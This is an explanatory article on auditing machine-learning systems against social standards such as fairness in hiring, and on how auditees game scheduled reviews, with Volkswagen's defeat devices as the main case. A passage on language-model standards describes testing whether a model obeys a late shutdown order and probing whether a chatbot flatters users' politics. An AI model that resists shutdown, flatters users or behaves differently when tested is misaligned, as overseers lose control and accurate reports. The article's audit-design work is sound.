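# Auditing machine-learning systems against social standards, and preventing the gaming of scheduled reviews

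## What an audit of a machine-learning system is, and why its timing matters

An audit of a machine-learning system is a structured check of the system, or the organisation behind it, against a stated standard, ending in a reported conclusion. Machine-learning software takes its behaviour from patterns in data, whereas ordinary software follows rules a programmer wrote. Employers use it to sort job applications, and online platforms use it to decide which posts a person sees. Reading the code seldom reveals whether such a system treats two groups of applicants alike, so somebody has to test it.

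The standards here are social standards, which are rules in law or published policy that express what a society expects of a system, such as equal treatment. The auditee is the developer, vendor or user whose system is under audit. An oversight body is a regulator or other public authority that requires audits, reads them or carries them out. Many audits are periodic reviews, which recur on a schedule that everyone knows in advance, often once a year. Gaming a review means acting to pass it without meeting the standard it is meant to check.

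### What counts as an audit

The IEEE, an engineers' association that sets many technical standards, defines a software audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes" to regulations, standards and procedures. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) start from that definition and distinguish a system's reliability from the harm it may do to society. A hiring tool can pass every engineering test and still turn away qualified women, just as a power plant can produce electricity without interruption and still pollute its surroundings.

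Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, needed a stricter definition to decide which studies to include in their survey, which covered 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022. They count an assessment as an audit if the people doing it work separately from the team that built the system, it has a named target, and it compares that target with stated expectations so that somebody has to answer for the result. This excludes a fairness study of an algorithm that researchers trained themselves purely as an illustration. Only some of the audits they reviewed led to the accountability that the auditors wanted.

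In their account, an audit usually has four stages: deciding what harm to look for, naming the standard, measuring, and reporting to people who can act. The standard can be as loose as a company's list of AI principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule. This US rule of thumb compares each group's selection rate, the share of its members who get the favourable outcome, and treats a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact.

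### Who audits, and what they examine

In an internal audit, a company's own employees examine its system. They can see training data and unfinished versions of the model, which companies tend to guard as trade secrets, and they can do the audit before launch, when the company can still drop the product. But according to Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

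In a commissioned third-party audit, the auditee hires an outside firm. Laws that require audits are typically written for this arrangement. The auditee often chooses and pays the auditor, and Birhane and colleagues class any auditor with such a contract as "internal", like the company's own staff. It seems more useful to distinguish outside firms from staff, because an outside firm has its own reputation to protect, though its fee also gives it a reason to please the auditee.

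A regulator-led audit rests on legal powers rather than a contract. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the 2024 EU AI Act, allows the European Commission's AI Office to enter the premises of companies it supervises, examine their records, order access to their systems and appoint outside auditors.

Journalists, academics and campaign groups also audit systems without being invited. The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and reported bias against defendants of colour. Uninvited auditors choose their own targets, but they struggle to get information and have little protection if the audited company retaliates.

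Audits also differ in what they examine. *Auditing large language models* (2023) distinguishes governance audits of an organisation's procedures, model audits of the trained model by itself, and application audits of a product built on the model. The same model can pass in one product and fail in another because the risk depends on the use. An error can do much more damage in software that identifies tumours than in software that identifies cats in photographs. The paper argues that the three kinds of audit give effective assurance only when they are coordinated.

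The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from a group of UK regulators, uses hate speech moderation as an example, in a passage that the law firm Gilbert + Tobin reproduces. A governance audit could read the platform's moderation policy, compare its definition of hate speech with the legal one and check whether people review the software's mistakes. An empirical audit could set up simulated users and record what the platform shows them. A platform with an excellent policy might still show those users a lot of abuse.

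### Where the practice comes from

Algorithm audits descend from two largely separate older practices, one of which is discrimination testing. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) recounts how, from the 1970s, social scientists, advocates and community organisers sent real people to look for housing. The testers were matched except for a trait such as race, so a difference in treatment pointed to that trait. In correspondence studies, researchers instead send fictional CVs to real employers and compare the replies.

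The landlords and employers did not know that a test was under way. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) describes the ethical problems this causes. Even telling an employer afterwards can do harm, for instance if they turned down a minority candidate and now regret it or face legal consequences. Social scientists have still generally accepted the method, and courts have found it legal.

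Audits of machine-learning systems also draw on financial auditing. When companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept checking by hand, "around the computer". The Equity Funding Corporation scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, both in the 1970s, pushed companies to build controls into their accounting software, and auditors then had to examine the software directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put more weight on detecting fraud. A company knows in advance about its yearly financial audit, which depends on its cooperation. Yearly reviews of machine-learning systems use measurements from discrimination testing but are scheduled like financial audits, so they lose the surprise of an unannounced test.

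When Raji and colleagues wrote in 2020, audits of algorithms were usually done by outsiders after release. One such audit had found that facial analysis software had much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Raji and colleagues proposed SMACTR, a framework for internal audits that runs alongside development and produces documents at each stage. They drew on aerospace, where engineers list the ways a design could fail before anyone builds it, and on medical devices, where manufacturers document every design step. They also argued for a fixed and vetted audit procedure, citing surveys of tax auditing in which such a procedure helped persuade companies to respect the results and pay. This is a good argument, but companies can prepare for a fixed procedure.

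### What a known date is worth

Suppose that meeting a standard costs a developer $20,000 a month, in wages for staff who double-check decisions or in lost business. Meeting it all year costs $240,000, and meeting it only in the month of the review costs $20,000. A developer who knows the review date and is willing to risk discovery can therefore save $220,000 a year. If the chance of discovery between reviews is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $4.4 million for cheating to lose money on average. This calculation leaves out reputation and conscience, which keep many developers honest. Researchers in inspection theory, a branch of game theory, work out schedules that reduce the gain from cheating.

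Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clear example of a product built to pass a test. In 2006 the company's engineers began to design a diesel engine for stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Adjusting a diesel engine for better fuel economy raises these emissions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (January 2017), the people responsible realised that they could not meet the limits and also attract enough customers, so they turned to software to pass the tests.

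US regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a stationary car run at speed, and published the sequence of speeds for each test. Volkswagen's software recognised the sequence and switched the engine into a mode that met the emissions limits. On the road, it cut back the emissions controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Around 2012 parts began to fail, and engineers suspected that the cleaner mode was straining the exhaust system. They made the software better at detecting tests by adding a check on the steering wheel's angle, so that cars would spend less time in that mode. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, carried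 such software.

Routine checks did not catch Volkswagen's defeat devices. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress, explains that manufacturers had to retest cars after production and that the EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem when they measured emissions on the road for a non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation. They published the results in March 2014. Volkswagen employees then gave regulators misleading explanations for more than 18 months. The company eventually agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones. A BMW diesel in the same study met its emissions targets, so diesel technology could meet the standard. The EPA had already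 accused Volkswagen and Chrysler of using such devices in 1973.

Volkswagen's engineers exploited a known emissions test procedure, but they did not know when a particular car would be tested, so they needed software to detect the test. An auditee who knows the date of a review needs no such software, because they can plan to behave differently on that date.

### Honest change, optimising for the test, and deception

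A poor result between reviews does not prove gaming. For example, a hiring tool might put forward 40% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants at its January review. The women's rate is 85% of the men's, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. In June, a researcher finds rates of 40% and 30%, a ratio of 75%, which is below the rule's 80% threshold. There are at least three possible explanations for these results.

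The vendor may have retrained the tool on newer data in March, or the mix of applicants may have changed. Such changes are honest because nobody acted with the review in mind. The vendor may not know that anything has gone wrong, so the remedy is to measure more often.

The vendor may instead have known that the auditor would use last year's applications, and adjusted the tool until it did well on them. Every figure in the audit report is then true, but the result does not carry over to new applicants. There is no sharp line between optimising for the test in this way and desirable preparation, in which the developer fixes the problem for good, which is the purpose of the review. Preparation becomes gaming when the improvement is limited to the test.

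In the remaining history, the vendor gave the auditor a different version of the tool from the one employers use, or falsified the records. This is deliberate deception, as Volkswagen practised. It differs from optimising for the test because the vendor misleads the auditor about what is being examined, and this difference matters for both the penalty and the method of detection.

The diesel investigations show how easily an observer could confuse the three. The International Council on Clean Transportation had also found that some diesel cars from other makers exceeded the limits in real driving, but when Yacobucci wrote in September 2015, only Volkswagen had been accused in that investigation of using a defeat device. Regulators knew where to look because of the gap between laboratory and road results. They established deception only after more than a year of further tests and questions,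 when Volkswagen admitted installing the software.

### The reviews now in law

New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers, among other duties, how they assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system has to keep monitoring it after sale, throughout the system's lifetime.

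Article 72 differs in kind from the other two because the provider monitors itself and no outside auditor delivers a yearly verdict. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs and uses them to evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the Act. It follows a monitoring plan that forms part of the system's technical documentation. The appeal for an oversight body is a record of the months between reviews, although the auditee keeps that record. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

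The high-risk duties themselves do not yet apply. The European Union postponed them in July 2026, from a general starting date of 2 August 2026, to two later ones:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices

Late technical standards were a main reason. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

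Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the postponement did not affect. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of regulation, lists the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for systems in one part of Annex I. But the requirements that providers of those systems must monitor against do not start until August 2028, and it is unclear what the duty requires of them before then.

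The new dates give vendors a reason to leave the design of their systems alone. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A vendor who releases a hiring tool in November 2027 to stay outside the duties breaks no rule, so this is not gaming. But the vendor would lose the exemption by changing the design significantly, even to make the tool fairer.

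## Turning a social value into a standard that can be tested

Nobody can measure "equal treatment in hiring" directly. Before an audit can begin, somebody has to choose a criterion that states what counts as equal treatment. The criterion needs a metric, the quantity the auditor calculates, and a threshold, the value that separates a pass from a fail. Somebody also has to decide what happens if the system fails. Different people are often responsible for these decisions, and sometimes one is never made.

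New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, is a good example. The table combines accounts of the law in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025). Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for a company that sells software for these audits.

| Step | Choice under the New York law | Who decides |
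|---|---|---|
| Value | Hiring tools should not be biased by race or sex | The city |
| Criterion | Groups should have similar selection rates | The city |
| Metric | Impact ratio: a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group | The city, but the auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data |
| Threshold | None that the city enforces | Each reader of the report |
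| Consequence | The employer publishes a summary, and a poor ratio brings no penalty | The city |

Small technical choices can undo the original aim. American Indian and Alaska Native people make up about 0.2% of New Yorkers, so an auditor could usually leave them out of the audit, even though the law is meant to protect groups like theirs. The lack of a minimum impact ratio matters more, because an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 has still met the audit requirement once it publishes the summary.

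Choosing a threshold also means choosing who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, in which the tester starts with a presumption and rejects it only on strong evidence. An auditor who presumes that a system complies will pass some bad systems, while one who presumes that it doesn't will fail some good ones and require the developer to supply the evidence. How many mistakes of each kind to accept is a political question, but the auditor has to answer it if lawmakers don't.

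### Three meanings of equal treatment

Suppose that a hiring tool recommends some applicants and turns down the rest. Write R = 1 for a recommendation, Y = 1 for an applicant who would do the job well, and G for the applicant's group, which is either a or b. P(R=1 | G=a) is then the probability that a member of group a gets a recommendation. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines three criteria for the risk scores that courts use, and they carry over to hiring:

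- Demographic parity: P(R=1 | G=a) = P(R=1 | G=b)
- Equal error rates: P(R=1 | Y=0, G=a) = P(R=1 | Y=0, G=b) and P(R=0 | Y=1, G=a) = P(R=0 | Y=1, G=b)
- Equal predictive value: P(Y=1 | R=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 | R=1, G=b)

Demographic parity means that the tool recommends the same share of each group. People who favour it often believe that past discrimination explains any difference in qualifications, and that employers should not perpetuate it. An auditor can report a shortfall as the difference between two groups' recommendation rates, called the demographic parity gap, or as the ratio between them, called the impact ratio. The auditor does not need to know Y, which helps because employers rarely find out how well the people they rejected would have done.

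Under equal error rates, unqualified applicants in both groups have the same chance of being mistakenly recommended, and qualified applicants in both groups have the same chance of being mistakenly rejected. The moral idea is that one group should not bear more of the tool's mistakes than the other. In court, a defendant who would not reoffend should be no more likely to be labeled high-risk because of race.

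Equal predictive value means that a recommendation is equally reliable whoever is recommended. If 80% of recommended men but only 60% of recommended women did the job well, employers would have a reason to give less weight to the tool's recommendations of women. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that the central question in US civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and this criterion is the closest of the three to that question. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work.

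A simpler idea is to forbid the tool from using race or sex as an input. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) criticises computer scientists for equating this with the legal ban on deliberate discrimination. This rule also does not guarantee equal treatment. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that a tool without access to race can still infer it from related facts, such as the languages an applicant speaks.

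### Why the three conflict

The argument over ProPublica's audit of COMPAS was largely about which criterion to use. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. Chouldechova checked the scores of 6,150 defendants in Broward County and found roughly equal predictive value at every cutoff from 4 up on the ten-point scale, but unequal error rates.

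The conflict follows from arithmetic. The base rate (p) is the share of a group that is qualified. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people the tool recommends, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people it recommends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recommended people who are qualified.

In a group of N people, the tool makes p × N × TPR correct recommendations. For each correct one, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Dividing the incorrect recommendations by the number of unqualified people, (1 − p) × N, gives Chouldechova's identity:

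FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, only p can differ on the right-hand side. Different base rates therefore force different false positive rates. Here is an example in which PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 (p = 0.5) | 200 (p = 0.2) |
| Correct recommendations | 400 | 160 |
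| All recommendations | 500 | 200 |
| Incorrect recommendations | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get a recommendation as one from group B. The tool also fails demographic parity, because it recommends 50% of group A and 20% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.4.

The vendor can improve one of these figures only by making another worse. Raising group B's false positive rate to 0.20 would add 120 incorrect recommendations, leaving only half of group B's recommendations correct. Cutting group A's false positive rate to 0.05 while keeping its PPV at 0.8 would make the tool miss 80% of group A's qualified applicants. Demographic parity at 50% would require the tool to recommend 500 people from group B, of whom at most 200 are qualified.

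*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for tools that give each person a score rather than a yes or no. Its fairness conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a better program could have reduced the conflict but not removed it.

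Some people reject the base rates themselves. An employer usually learns who is "qualified" from managers' ratings. If managers underrate one group, its recorded base rate will be too low, and a tool with equal predictive value will reproduce their bias. The identity holds for the recorded figures even if they are wrong. An auditor who uses equal predictive value or equal error rates should therefore check how the employer measured performance.

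The conflict also means that a vendor who can choose the criterion after seeing the results will often find one that the tool satisfies. In the example, the vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool is equally reliable for both groups and finds the same share of qualified people in each. The oversight body should fix the criterion before anyone takes a measurement, and it should expect to defend its choice on moral grounds because there is no mathematical reason to prefer any of the three.

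### The four-fifths rule and the legal test

The best-known threshold in this field is the four-fifths rule, which requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The EEOC (1978) and three other federal agencies adopted it in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guide to hiring software, gives an example in which 48 of 80 White applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants pass a personality test. The pass rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.5, which is below the threshold.

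A ratio below the line does not prove discrimination by itself. US law forbids practices with a "disparate impact", meaning that they exclude one group disproportionately without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied this idea to a company that required a high school diploma and an intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to doing the job well. A case typically turns on three questions:

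1. Does a particular practice cause a disparate impact?
2. If so, can the employer show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity?
3. If the employer can, is there an alternative that works about as well and excludes fewer people?

The four-fifths rule applies only to the first question. A warehouse could lawfully use a lifting test that far fewer women than men pass, if the job requires the lifting and no better test exists. The third question matters especially for software. The EEOC noted that developers often produce several comparably effective versions of an algorithm, and that an employer who does not adopt a less discriminatory one may be liable.

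Even on the first question, the rule is a rough guide. If an employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but the gap is far too large to be chance, and 500 fewer women than men are selected. If a small firm selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. Under the guidelines, smaller gaps can count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if the numbers are small.

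*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) describes how computer scientists took the rule out of this setting, turned it into a formula, named the formula "disparate impact" and built it into popular fairness software. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and they also examine whether the comparison uses the right population. For a fire station in Brooklyn, the right population might be the people of Brooklyn or of the whole city.

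The impact ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool advances 90% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.89, which looks acceptable. But it rejects 10% of men and 20% of women, so women are twice as likely to be rejected. A vendor could exploit this by having the auditor measure an early stage that nearly everybody passes.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion the US Justice Department issued in June, declares the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional. It mainly argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. On this view, disparate-impact law covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of deliberate discrimination, and ordinary hiring requirements count as job-related unless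 they are irrational or arbitrary.

Former agency leaders disagree, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on deliberate discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They add that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to withdraw the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. But the three legal questions come from a statute, which the EEOC cannot repeal and which private plaintiffs and state agencies can still rely on. Auditors can go on reporting impact ratios, which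 describe a system whatever their legal status. A ratio of 0.8 was never the legal limit, so auditors should avoid calling it that.

### Duties without a number

Some laws set no metric. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and to children. According to Cen and Alur, the platform assesses the risks and monitors its own remedies, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Act therefore sets a precise and severe penalty but leaves the criterion, metric and threshold largely to the platform.

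A platform might promise to review 90% of reports about children's safety within 24 hours, which an auditor can check. But a platform that allowed itself 72 hours would pass more easily, and neither benchmark measures how many children came to harm. The auditor has to judge whether the benchmark is demanding enough as well as whether the platform met it.

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* treats a check against a firm's own goals as weaker than an audit, which uses outside standards. Its example is the outside assessments that US privacy settlements require companies to obtain. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although in the same period it lost several court rulings, including some in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

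A critical auditor does not solve the problem. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018. In their 89-page final report, published in 2020, the auditors described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". But no benchmark defined failure, and nobody could force the company to change. It promised to adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals.

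Lawmakers have reason to leave these duties open, because they cannot choose a sensible number for each platform and each new harm. A regulator could still require every platform to publish its benchmarks before the year begins. The platform could not then wait and pick the ones it happened to meet, and outsiders could object to a weak benchmark in time to change it.

### Written standards for language models

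Developers of language models, the software behind AI chatbots, have begun to publish descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. The text generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. Anthropic compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom employers trust to use their judgment without a rigid checklist. The text also includes a few "hard constraints", things Claude should never do. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, note that the 84-page document names Claude itself as its primary audience. An auditor who uses it as a standard therefore has to adapt a text written for another purpose.

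Microsoft's September 2026 draft code relies more on rules. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

An auditor can turn a rule about shutdown into a test fairly directly. The model gets a long task, such as reorganising a company's files, and a person with clear authority orders it to stop when the task is nearly finished. The order comes late because the auditor learns little if the model has no reason to continue. Before running the test, the auditor writes down what counts as a pass, for instance that the model changes no further files. The auditor then varies the task, the wording and the moment of the order, so that the model cannot pass by having learned one scenario.

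Anthropic's text is harder to convert into a test because it says Claude should not undermine "appropriate" human oversight, and the auditor has to decide what is appropriate. For example, the order to stop might come from a junior employee whose authority is unclear, or stopping halfway might leave hospital records unreadable. A model might reasonably ask a question before stopping, and two graders could disagree about whether it passed.

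The auditor can measure this disagreement. Suppose two graders each pass 80 of 100 replies and give the same verdict on 84. If each had passed 80% of the replies at random, they would have agreed on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (84 − 68)/(100 − 68) = 0.5. At this level of agreement, a model's score of 80% partly reflects who graded it, so the auditor should clarify the pass conditions before comparing the score with last year's.

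### Precise thresholds or broad standards

A precise threshold makes results easy to compare from year to year, leaves a paid auditor little room to please the client, and lets developers know in advance what they have to achieve. The drawback is that developers can aim for the number itself. If a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, its impact ratio is 0.75. The vendor could raise the ratio to 0.8 by selecting 20 more qualified women, but also by rejecting 25 more men (300/375 = 0.8), which wouldn't help any women.

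Aiming for a ratio of 0.8 can also be unlawful. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the case of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city threw out the results, partly because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. The ruling is a serious objection to treating 0.8 as a target, but a weaker one to using the ratio to decide which tools deserve a closer look.

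Broad standards are harder to game in this way because there is no single figure to reach, and they can cover harms that nobody foresaw. Anthropic similarly argues for judgment on the grounds that rules may fail to anticipate a situation, though it accepts that fixed rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test. But a broad standard leaves discretion to the auditor, and an auditee that chooses and pays its auditor can look for one who interprets "appropriate" or "reasonable" generously.

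A periodic review probably works better if the auditor uses a numerical threshold to decide when to open an inquiry and a broad standard to settle it. The 1978 guidelines worked roughly this way, in that a ratio below 0.8 led to questions about sample size, recruitment and the needs of the job. This takes more work than reading off a ratio, and the auditor needs enough independence to use the discretion well. Reporting the selection rates behind the ratio also helps. If the women's rate stays at 30% while the men's falls from 40% to 37.5%, the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.80, and a reader who sees only the ratio will assume that women gained.

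## Getting access and taking the measurement

Once somebody has chosen a criterion, an auditor can apply it to a particular system. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) divides this work into planning, fieldwork and reporting, an order adapted from audits of ordinary information systems. In planning, the auditor sets the scope and identifies the exact version of the system. Fieldwork means getting access, choosing data, measuring, and working out how uncertain the measurement is.

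Suppose an employer screens applications with a vendor's hiring tool. Last year 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, and the tool recommended 300 of the men and 250 of the women. The employer's criterion is demographic parity, and its own policy requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The ratio is 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83, so the tool appears to pass.

### Scope and version

The vendor's model scores each applicant, the employer sets the cutoff, and a recruiter can overrule the result. An auditor who examines only the scores may miss a cutoff that excludes far more women than a slightly lower one would. Cen and Alur point out that New York's rules do not settle whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision.

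*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes a broad audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, whose staff use a commercial search platform to draw up shortlists for employers. The audit used about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Men and women fared about equally overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women were shortlisted at only 0.786 times the rate of men. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the records, so comparing selection rates by age could not have revealed their absence. The paper states that its funding covered only bias and fairness, so readers know that the audit did not measure privacy risks.

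The auditor also records the tool's version and settings. In the example, this might be version 4.2 with a cutoff of 70 points. For a chatbot, the record would include the developer's standing instructions to the model and any filters around it. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) compared New York audits from 2023 and 2024. They often could not interpret a changed impact ratio because the reports gave no version number to show whether the vendor had altered the tool.

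### Queries, internals and documents

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and train it further. Grey-box access allows part of this. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data, code and the developer's own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds records of company decisions and interviews with staff.

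| Access | A question it can answer about the hiring tool | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the tool recommend men and women at similar rates? | What causes the difference? |
| Model internals | Can the model infer an applicant's sex from the rest of the CV? | Did the vendor know about the difference? |
| Documents and staff | What did the vendor know, and what did it try? | Does the finished tool behave as the documents describe? |

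Black-box access is enough to calculate an impact ratio if the auditor has suitable applications to submit and the vendor does not alter its answers for the auditor. Cen and Alur argue that every audit should include at least black-box access. An auditor cannot tell how a tool behaves from its training data alone, because a vendor can train many different models on the same data, and some of those models may treat women better than others do. Queries test the model that the employer uses. The auditor can also use the same queries on a competitor's tool, and the vendor doesn't have to reveal its trade secrets.

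An auditor can't prove that a system never fails just by querying it. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and sees no failures. A system that fails 0.3% of the time would produce that result about one time in 20, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. At a million uses a year, that system would fail about 3,000 times. Rare failures may also depend on unusual inputs that a random sample would almost certainly miss.

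Access to internals makes the search more efficient, because the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would move the output most and try those first. Partial access can also help. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a 2026 paper, recommends showing outside evaluators the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible outputs. An auditor who wants to know how often a model would answer "yes" to a question can then read the probability instead of repeating the query thousands of times.

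Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect conversations in which this does not happen. With access to internals, the auditor can train a second program to predict from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program cannot do this, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to that information. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a hiring model represents an applicant's sex. Neither result is conclusive, because the second program may miss information that is there, and a model may contain information without using it.

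Documents and staff can reveal what a developer intended and knew, which often matters in law. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". Its own data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and a whistleblower made this public in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the formula could have made the company justify or drop it. But an auditor who relies on documents has to trust whoever wrote them. Benbouzid and colleagues therefore distinguish disclosed information from the auditor's own experiments, which can be used to check it.

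The case for going beyond black-box access is strongest for language models, whose possible inputs are too varied to sample well, and weaker for a yearly impact ratio. Cen and Alur doubt that New York's audits need more than black-box access, because the city's law concerns outcomes and the metrics are simple rates. If the ratio is poor, the auditor will want to see the system's internals or documents to find out why.

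An audit report should list what the auditor could see and do, because labels for access can mislead. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a 2026 paper on investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" for a company that holds the logs and settings of a system it bought but cannot see inside the model. Casper and colleagues use the same word for partial access to a model's internals. The Barcelona agency had grey-box access in the first sense. Its supplier disclosed neither how the search matched candidates nor the results of any fairness tests, and nobody recorded which candidates the search had left out.

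Auditors often get less access than they want because developers fear leaks. Developers can instead let auditors run tests on the developer's servers without copying the model. Auditors write the tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Developers can also bring auditors to a secure room on site, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality rules, and Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit, may be a greater risk than auditors. Someone with remote access could still reconstruct the model through a clever set of requests, so it needs care.

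### Historical data and test data

The rules for New York City's hiring law define historical data as data from an employer's real use of a tool, and call all other data "test data". An auditor may use test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, and the published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and how the auditor obtained them.

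Historical data show what happened to real applicants, but the rules let auditors pool data from several employers. This can hide a problem at each of them. The totals in the example might come from two employers:

| | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.50 (women) |
| Employer 2 | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.67 (men) |
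| Both | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 0.83 (women) |

Each employer's own ratio is below 0.8, yet both could publish the pooled ratio of 0.83. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in a published audit came from the employer that posted it.

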